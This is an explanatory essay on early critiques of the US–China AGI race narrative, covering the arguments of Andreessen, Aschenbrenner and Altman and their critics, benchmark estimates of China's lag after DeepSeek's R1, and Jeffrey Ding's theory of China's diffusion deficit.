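# Early critiques of the US–China AGI race narrative, before DeepSeek

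## What was the race narrative, and who were its critics?

In 2023 and 2024 a growing number of American technologists, investors and officials described artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The race narrative, as its critics came to call it, held that both countries were racing to AGI, that the first to reach it would gain lasting dominance, and that the United States therefore had to move fast. Its critics were scattered and made different arguments: that China was behind, that it was slow to spread new technology through its economy, that its government was not visibly trying to build AGI first, and that it already regulated AI. Some added that talk of a race would cause the contest Americans feared and make AI less safe. The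 argument changed on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and that came close to the best American systems.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history published by Transformer, dates American worry about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. (Its author is writing a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics, so the history comes from the critics' side.) Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American firms would make them fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. These people feared losing a general lead in a useful technology. After OpenAI released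 ChatGPT in November 2022, officials in the Biden administration began to worry specifically that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep the advantage for good.

Such an advantage is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the idea well before ChatGPT, though without great-power rivalry in mind. It is usually discussed together with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. AGI alone would amount to a very large supply of competent workers. Some advocates of the race narrative expect developers to put those workers onto AI research and reach superintelligence within a year or so. They expect superintelligence,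 rather than AGI itself, to win wars. Everyday usage blurs the distinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, give the common meaning of AGI as AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever has it first. Defining AGI that way assumes the conclusion about dominance instead of arguing for it.

Export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, were the main policy that grew out of these worries. The largest AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and American firms such as Nvidia design the best ones, so restricting the supply looked like a way for Washington to slow China down. The Biden administration issued the first broad rules in October 2022, widened them in October 2023 and December 2024, and added a framework in January 2025 governing where such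 chips could go. The Trump administration withdrew that framework in May 2025. It also banned a further Nvidia chip that spring, then dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president in person, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts. A person can favour slowing China's AI development without favouring speeding up America's, or the reverse.

### Four claims in one

The race narrative sounds like a single statement, but it contains four:

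- China is trying to reach AGI first.
- China could succeed.
- Whoever arrives first gains lasting dominance.
- The United States must therefore speed up and accept fewer rules.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. A government might want AGI badly but lack the chips to build it. It might have the chips but prefer to use them in factories and hospitals. Two countries might reach AGI a few months apart and find that the lead made little difference to either. And even if the rival is close and the prize enormous, hurrying is a mistake if it leads developers to build a system nobody can control, because the country that gets there first would lose too.

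The demand for speed and lighter rules depends on the other three claims, or on substitutes for them. A critic who refutes one of the three therefore weakens the case for that demand, but does not weaken the other two claims. In much of the disagreement in 2023 and 2024, people refuted claims that their opponents had not made, or had made only about the future.

### Who made the case

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, gave the version of the race narrative that put the most emphasis on lighter regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, Andreessen (2023) tried to debunk most of the usual fears about AI, but wrote that "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He said the Chinese Communist Party meant to spread its AI wherever it powered 5G networks, lent money under its Belt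 and Road programme or supplied consumer apps such as TikTok. He therefore argued that big American AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they could. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, quotes the slogan from the end of the essay, "We win, they lose."

This argument is about exported technology and political influence. It doesn't depend on AGI, and evidence about China's AGI plans hardly affects it. Andreessen also noticed how well the argument worked. That July, he said his conversations with Washington policymakers "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

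The fullest statement came a year later, in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published in June. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He noted that the computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. He argued that these trends, along with improvements that turned chatbots into agents, had taken models in four years from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-school student's. Another jump of that size, he wrote, would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

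Aschenbrenner then argued that a lead in superintelligence could bring military dominance, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. With a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, the American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superhuman researchers would get through decades of weapons development in that time. He thought it might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a gap of 20 or 30 years can do, but the claim that a short lead in AI would open such a gap depends on his forecast of explosive research progress.

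Aschenbrenner was more careful about China than a chapter title like "The Free World Must Prevail" suggests. He thought Chinese language models were at best level with those of second-tier American labs, and that Western labs had made all the key breakthroughs of recent years. But he argued that China had a clear path to catching up "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", because it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal algorithms from poorly secured American labs. He openly assumed that China would make this effort in the future, so evidence that Beijing was not racing in 2024 does not refute him. It does raise the question of how much a country should stake on such an assumption, particularly if acting on it might make it come true.

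Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to lock down their secrets, and he expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not ask for deregulation, and he held that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a gentler version of the case to general readers in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would advance an AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he added (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He said America was ahead, but its lead was "far from guaranteed". As evidence of rivals' intentions, he cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of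 the AI race would rule the world, though neither is about AGI in particular.

Altman asked for a US-led coalition and four kinds of public action: better security for data centres and the trained models inside them, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms. He offered the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for such an institution, according to Axios (2024), which interviewed him the day before the article appeared. These proposals were very different from Andreessen's programme. Yet Altman had also told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The two positions are compatible, since a person can want some rules and fear others, but people who wanted no rules could quote his warning about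 China.

By late 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had endorsed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI first, deny rivals the means to do so and negotiate from a position of strength. The narrative also had official backers. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

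### Who answered

The first critics were scholars of China and technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter, was already disputing the idea of an AI arms race when he was at Oxford. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), he said that China's prowess was exaggerated. In June 2023, he, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jenny Xiao published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They disputed that China was about to catch up and that American regulation would give it the lead. Chinese developers, they wrote, depended heavily on American research and chips and worked under stricter rules than their American counterparts. They compared the alarm to the "bomber gap" and "missile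 gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

Toner, Xiao and Ding did not discuss AGI, or what the first country to build it would gain. Someone who believed that country would gain a decisive strategic advantage could accept all their facts and still reply that a lead of two or three years was worth defending, whatever the consequences. They were not opponents of the policy establishment either. Toner's own centre had been an early source of the idea that Washington could use chips to hold China back. Other scholars in this group concentrated on Beijing's intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke later put that case most directly, writing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

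Safety researchers instead criticized the belief that the first to arrive wins, and the demand for speed that comes with it. In the TIME essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, took up a worry common among AI developers, that if Western researchers "don't sprint forward, someone less responsible will". Grace argued that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that with advanced AI the winner may be the AI itself. This objection depends on how likely one thinks it is that developers will lose control of what they build, not on facts about China, so no Chinese model could refute it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) still held that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

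But some safety researchers disagreed with her. Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Amodei had founded Anthropic to focus on it. Both concluded that the dangers of AI were a reason for democracies to build AGI first.

The remaining critics were journalists and writers on political economy, who asked what evidence there was of a Chinese AGI effort and who stood to gain from the story. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traced how AI labs and their investors had moved over two years from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a zero-sum contest. She argued that such language wins government support but also gives China a reason to join a risky race. When the Commission made its recommendation that November, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind it "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published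 the same day. The question of who gains is the weaker half of this critique, because Andreessen and Aschenbrenner's financial stakes in AI are a good reason to check what they wrote but don't settle whether they were right.

### From mid-2023 to DeepSeek's R1

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman warns the Senate that regulation could help China |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding publish their article; Andreessen publishes his essay |
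| October 2023 | The Biden administration tightens its chip rules |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" |
| July 2024 | Altman's article appears in The Washington Post |
| August 2024 | Werner argues that an arms race is avoidable |
| October 2024 | Amodei endorses the entente strategy |
| November 2024 | The Commission recommends an AGI programme; Lovely answers in Obsolete |
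| December 2024 | Washington extends export controls again; DeepSeek releases its V3 model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI |

Until January 2025, critics of the race narrative could simply point to the gap between American and Chinese models. DeepSeek's release of R1 that month made this argument much harder, because a Chinese company had built an advanced model despite more than two years of export controls. American Affairs later recalled the release as a moment when Chinese AI took America by surprise. Critics who wrote before then could not know how their predictions would turn out, so their texts are worth testing now.

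The date marks a shift in American attention more than a sudden jump in Chinese ability. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1, and it drew much less notice. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that GLM-4, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in early 2024, already matched the best Western models. That looks generous, since Aschenbrenner had every reason to play Chinese models up and still placed them no higher than America's second tier in June 2024.

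A new US administration took office in the same week. It made the race official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was titled "Winning the Race" and, as Lawfare describes, took dominance in that race as its primary goal. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Sacks was using the quality of one company's model to argue for fewer rules. R1 was strong evidence that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, but it was hardly evidence that Beijing had set out to build AGI, or that the first country to build it would dominate the rest.

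## How far behind was China, and did DeepSeek prove the critics wrong?

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote their June 2023 essay against people who used China as a reason not to regulate AI, as Altman had in his warning to the Senate. In the same month, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had called America's position "relatively precarious". Eric Schmidt had claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that in language models China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". Ding later said the essay portrayed China as a fast follower, a country that copies advances soon after others make them.

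People have since confused three claims about this lag: that China is behind now, that it will stay behind, and that its lag gives the United States time to make AI safe. Benchmarks can show whether China is behind on a given date. The second claim is a forecast. The third depends on how long it takes to make AI safe, which we can't learn from a Chinese model's performance.

### The evidence in 2023

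The estimate that China was years behind came from conversations in which Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years, perhaps more. The systematic evidence suggested a smaller gap. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, published that April, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large models that Chinese labs released between 2020 and 2022, and judged the best of them "not far behind" the West. They used a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, as a rough proxy for ability, and several Chinese models had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3. They also collected scores on English-language tests. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for instance, had set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

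Oddly, two of the same people wrote "years, not months" only two months later, most likely because they were now comparing Chinese models with GPT-4 rather than GPT-3. Every dated model in the April study came out before ChatGPT, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese labs had roughly caught up with GPT-3 but had nothing close to GPT-4. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot as an answer to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples, and early users found that the chatbot made mistakes in basic maths.

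The essay also warned against headline numbers. Forbes had admired WuDao 2.0, a 2021 system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But WuDao 2.0 was a set of models, and their combined parameter count was a poor measure of what any one of them could do.

Chips were the most concrete obstacle that Toner, Xiao and Ding named. They found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia's chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Ding and Xiao had seen the shortage of computing power in the training runs. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model, which had about 200 billion parameters, after 40 billion tokens (fragments of words), whereas OpenAI had trained the slightly smaller GPT-3 on about 300 billion. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days and stopped after 35.

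Censorship was another obstacle. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The essay also cited strict rules on AI, a slowing economy that was pushing start-ups abroad, and a habit of reworking foreign research. It compared Chinese labs to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

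They concluded that American policymakers could regulate from "a position of strength". They wanted legislation to enforce the risk frameworks that the federal government had already drafted, though policymakers still had to make decisions about outside auditors, transparency and liability. They doubted that such rules would slow American companies much. They also acknowledged that China's AI developers "may yet turn a corner".

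The critics' estimates of the gap shrank over the next 18 months. In August 2024 Werner put China about a year behind on public benchmarks. She also doubted that the United States could easily keep its lead in the medium term, because knowledge of how to build the best models leaked quickly, Meta was giving away models close to the frontier, and Chinese companies could train advanced models on older chips if they accepted some waste.

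Ding restated the essay's case on 19 December 2024 in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the economics podcast The New Bazaar. He conceded that one obstacle, the shortage of good Chinese-language text, had faded because Chinese labs now trained on English as well. He said China was "getting pretty close to the US" on benchmarks, patents and highly cited papers. His confidence in America now rested mostly on what he calls China's diffusion deficit, its weakness at spreading inventions through the economy. He named Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba as examples of strong Chinese labs, about a week before DeepSeek released V3.

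### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its V3 was a general-purpose language model like OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two on a composite of four benchmarks, with the best result of the period on each set to 100, and GPT-4o scored 95.5 to V3's 94.1. A tracker called *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and shows a larger gap. It places V3 level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and so 9.8 months behind.

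R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and was even closer. DeepSeek reported that it solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the leading model of its type. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it reported 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. Open-weight models, such as V3 and R1, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. For each one, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. R1 was 130 days behind. Counting back from its release gives 12 September 2024, the date that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists for OpenAI's first reasoning models, so DeepSeek took about four months to match a new kind of system.

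That is fast following, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate of "years, not months", which looks too high even for 2023. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months and never by more than 14. Werner's estimate of about a year was closer.

R1 also weakened the slipstream argument but did not refute it. OpenAI had not published its method for training o1, so DeepSeek could not rework a foreign paper. It had to find a method that worked, and it then published the result. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that such a model was possible, and OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

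Chips and censorship mattered less than the essay had suggested, at least for these models. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the first American export rules. Washington did not ban the chip until October 2023. Censorship makes a chatbot evasive about Tiananmen Square, but it does not stop a model from solving equations or writing code, which R1 did well.

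### The six-million-dollar model

Much of the shock came from V3's reported training cost. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that training had taken 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators compared this with the budgets of entire American companies. But DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips.

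The number is believable for the run alone. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Dividing by DeepSeek's chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about six times higher, but GPT-4 was 21 months older. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Aschenbrenner cited, a developer at the end of 2024 would have needed only about a seventh of GPT-4's computing power to match it. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but not by much. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and attributes most claims of superior Chinese efficiency to bad chip accounting.

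The same estimates are weak evidence that R1 was not part of an all-out state effort to build AGI. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI announced a month later, took nearly ninety times as many. A state putting its full resources into AGI would presumably have used more computing power than R1 took. But Beijing could have had other projects, or it could have started one after seeing R1. We also can't tell from R1's scores whether the government ordered the work, tolerated it or barely noticed it.

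R1 undermined the simplest and most quotable critique, that Americans could relax because Chinese AI was years away. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, notes that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek's early work, while participants in the wider American debate "did not see the lab's success coming". R1 did not undermine the other critics' main arguments. Ding had largely conceded the point on benchmarks a month before R1, and his remaining argument was about diffusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case concerned Beijing's aims and Grace's concerned losing control of AI, and neither relied on China being behind.

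### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the current gap range from about two to ten months. Many compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. This is a fair stand-in because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it misses any Chinese company that keeps its best model closed. The US government's measurement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), compares the two countries' models directly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* pools results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

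| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
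| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, because several people measured the same model. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates 2.2 months, but NIST found a gap of eight months. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one test, but scored only 44% against 78% on a private test of moving programs from one programming language to another. Across all the tests, NIST's ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's.

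NIST committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and the LessWrong post found the same pattern independently. Both facts weaken the suspicion that NIST, as part of a government whose policy is to win the race, chose tests that flatter American models. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

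The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). For anyone worried about military advantage, that difference matters more than a near-tie in mathematics.

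Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows how close a Chinese company can now come. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. On the separate index that Raschka uses, Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A lag grows by one day every day until the next release, so a figure for a single date partly reflects the timing of releases.

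Stanford's 2026 AI Index makes the strongest claim that China has caught up. According to Business Today (2026), it says that the performance gap "has effectively closed", that the two countries' models have traded the lead since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 was American. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the gap in scores or in time. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8% below the leading American model, which corresponds to a lag of three months. A small percentage gap can hide a lag that matters a good deal if progress is fast.

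China is still behind, most likely by three to eight months. The true American lead may be longer, because all these comparisons use models the public can buy or download, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The forecast that China would stay behind has held for three and a half years, but only in the sense that some gap remains. The forecast of a wide gap failed, and Werner was right to doubt it. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That describes the pattern so far, but it may not last. China now leads in open-weight models, and its best is about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

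### How much time does the lead buy?

The rules that Toner, Xiao and Ding had in mind would not set American developers back by years. Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of such rules, accepting the race framing for the sake of argument. American bills in 2025 mostly required the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. The post estimates that this adds about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that later rules requiring outside audits and checks on where chips are might add another 1%. It also estimates that the US has a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth one to two years. By that estimate, a 2% rise in costs would delay a developer by three to six days. If the rules actually added 10%, the delay would be two to four weeks.

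These are one blogger's estimates, and the conversion from money to time is crude, but even the higher figure is within a three-month lead. The critics' 2023 conclusion that America could regulate without losing its lead has therefore held up better than the estimate of China's lag on which they based it. That conclusion is less secure than it was, however. The same post warns that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold, which would shrink the lead far more than any safety rule yet proposed.

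If the United States had led by two or three years, its developers could have paused alone for a year to work on safety and still been ahead. A lead of three to eight months is too short for that, so anyone who wants a pause of that length has to persuade China to join it or accept losing the lead.

No single American company can use the whole US lead over China to slow down, either. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index. If one company stopped for three months to test its model, an American rival would probably pass it before a Chinese one did. A rule that bound all the American companies would remove the fear of losing ground to one another. Toner, Xiao and Ding did not give this reason for regulation, and R1 did not weaken it.

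## Could China put AI to use across its economy?

A strong model such as R1 does little for an economy until hospitals, factories and offices learn to use it, and Ding's main argument against the race narrative is about this adoption. He distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce inventions new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt inventions across its economy. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is strong at innovation but much weaker at diffusion.

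The argument bears mainly on the claim that whoever reaches AGI first gains lasting dominance. If Ding is right, China could fall behind even if it matched every American model within weeks, and the United States could waste a lead on every benchmark.

### Why adoption might matter more than invention

Economists call a few inventions, such as electricity, general-purpose technologies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding defines them by three properties: they keep improving for a long time, they come to be used in a great many industries, and they deliver their benefits only after other people have made further inventions to go with them. Electricity needed better power generation, factories with new layouts and appliances such as washing machines. In a 2026 South China Morning Post interview, *China vs. USA*, Ding says that America's productivity gain from electrification came four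 decades after the first electric dynamo.

Much of the argument follows from that delay. Over several decades an invention spreads abroad, so rivals end up with roughly the same knowledge. The difference between them then comes from how many firms use the technology. A country where more firms use it raises its productivity faster, and if it keeps that up for long enough, it has the stronger economy and can pay for a stronger military. Ding thinks widespread adoption depends above all on what he calls skill infrastructure, the colleges and training schemes that produce large numbers of competent engineers. He told Kaiser Kuo, in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), that leadership depends less on creating brilliant Silicon Valleys than on connecting them to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

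Ding (2024) draws his evidence from history in *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay adapted from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He sides with economic historians who give the spread of iron machinery through many trades more weight in explaining Britain's rise than inventions in cotton textiles, which many accounts credit. Britain's rivals had better colleges for expert scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics to a much wider public. Between 1870 and 1914, American manufacturers used machine tools almost everywhere, though the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American industry had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German industry.

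Japan is Ding's most useful case, because the rival theory predicts the wrong outcome. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries. If such industries decided economic leadership, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and further through the American economy. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly find this persuasive in their roundtable of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Wei and Solingen object that he infers which institutions work from which countries succeeded, and Ding accepts that he does not specify the exact arrangements in advance. Drezner adds that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology beforehand. That objection matters less here, since advocates of the race narrative also expect AI to transform most of the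 economy.

Another reviewer, David Kang, explains Japan's case more simply by its population, which was far smaller than that of the United States. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it can match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan came close despite its smaller population. Its total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. He also measures power by combining economic size with efficiency, because a populous state has to spend heavily on welfare and domestic security.

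This answers Kang's point about Japan better than the one about China. With 65% of American output and four times the population, China produces about 16% as much per person. At 25%, it would match America's total output, and a country could reach that level with fairly mediocre adoption of technology. The obstacle is China's slowing growth. Ding cites estimates that China's total factor productivity, its output relative to the labour and capital it uses, grew by 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and by 0.7% a year in the decade after.

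### The Soviet precedent

Ding thinks Americans have misjudged a rival before by counting its inventions and ignoring its factories. His example in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite, and Western observers saw a "rising technological juggernaut". By 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other. American policymakers also worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States.

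Soviet industry looked much less impressive. One study compared countries in nine areas of technology and ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations but worst at adopting them across the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that every major branch of Soviet industry used worse technology, on average, than its counterparts in the United States and Western Europe. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and it became clear that the earlier assessments had been far too high.

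The Soviet case shows that a country can spend heavily on research and achieve a series of famous firsts while its industry remains backward. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* recalls that commentators compared R1 with the Soviet satellite Sputnik. They usually meant this as a warning, but on Ding's reading of Soviet history the comparison is closer to reassuring.

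The Soviet case is a weaker guide to China's future. Soviet factories had little competition and limited trade with the technological leaders, while Chinese manufacturers compete fiercely at home and export all over the world. Ding himself lists openness to trade among the factors that speed adoption. The Soviet Union also remained a nuclear superpower while it lagged badly in civilian technology, so a country with that weakness can still be dangerous.

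### Measuring China's deficit

Ding's statistical evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries that the World Intellectual Property Organization publishes. He discussed the 2020 edition in his February 2023 testimony to the Commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. The testimony drew on his research for *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), which later appeared in the Review of International Political Economy.

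He sorted the index's indicators into innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. The first group contained measures of a country's best performers, such as the quality of its top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The second contained measures that correlate strongly with the spread of technology, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

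| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind | 1.9 | 20.3 | |

China is almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. But America also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, which suggests that part of China's drop is not specific to China. A very large country can easily have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets, but good links between business and universities have to exist across the whole country. Subtracting the American drop from the Chinese one leaves 18.4 places, a rough estimate of the deficit specific to China.

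Even that figure is less precise than it looks. Ranks show the order of countries but not the distance between them, so two countries 20 places apart could have similar scores or very different ones. Averaging also hides how much a country's ranks vary. A country that came first on one indicator and 93rd on another would have the same average, 47, as a country that came 47th on both, though only the former has a crippling weakness. Ding also sorted the indicators using his own judgment, and someone else might have sorted one or two differently.

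Rich countries tend to adopt more technology than poor ones, so China's average rank of about 47th may be unremarkable for its income level. A deficit due to income would still hold China back, but it might fade as the country grew richer.

Ding's other evidence is more concrete but older. In August 2024 he was still citing a ranking from a 2017 International Telecommunication Union report, which placed China 83rd in the world for access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. According to his figures from 2018, more than 85% of American firms had adopted cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud adoption matters because many companies use AI models that run on someone else's servers. Ding attributes China's slow uptake partly to government controls. Internet censorship and rules on where data may be stored made foreign cloud services hard for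 small businesses to use, while state-owned companies worried about data security.

To compare skills, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference, a deliberately low bar. In data for 2020 and 2021, he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. The comparison was a useful reply to reports that simply counted China's computer science graduates. But it counts universities rather than students, and it measures research when the question is how well a university teaches ordinary engineers.

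Chinese universities have also added AI degrees quickly. The education ministry approved an AI major only in 2018, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that more than 500 universities now offer AI-related degree tracks. This is consistent with the figure of 29, since a university can open a degree before it has the staff or equipment to teach it well. Ding cites a white paper in which Baidu and others complained that many Chinese universities lacked the computing power and data for practical training.

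In his testimony to the Commission, Ding recommended that Washington "keep calm", but the Commission did not take his advice. In September 2023, he told the Senate intelligence committee that claims about regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water" (Ding, 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He wanted more support for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses adopt new techniques.

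His theory supports that view of regulation better than the estimate that Chinese models were years behind does. In a contest that lasts decades, a safety rule that delays a new model by a few weeks makes almost no difference. But the theory does not favour every kind of regulation, because a rule that discouraged thousands of small firms from using AI would set a country back far more.

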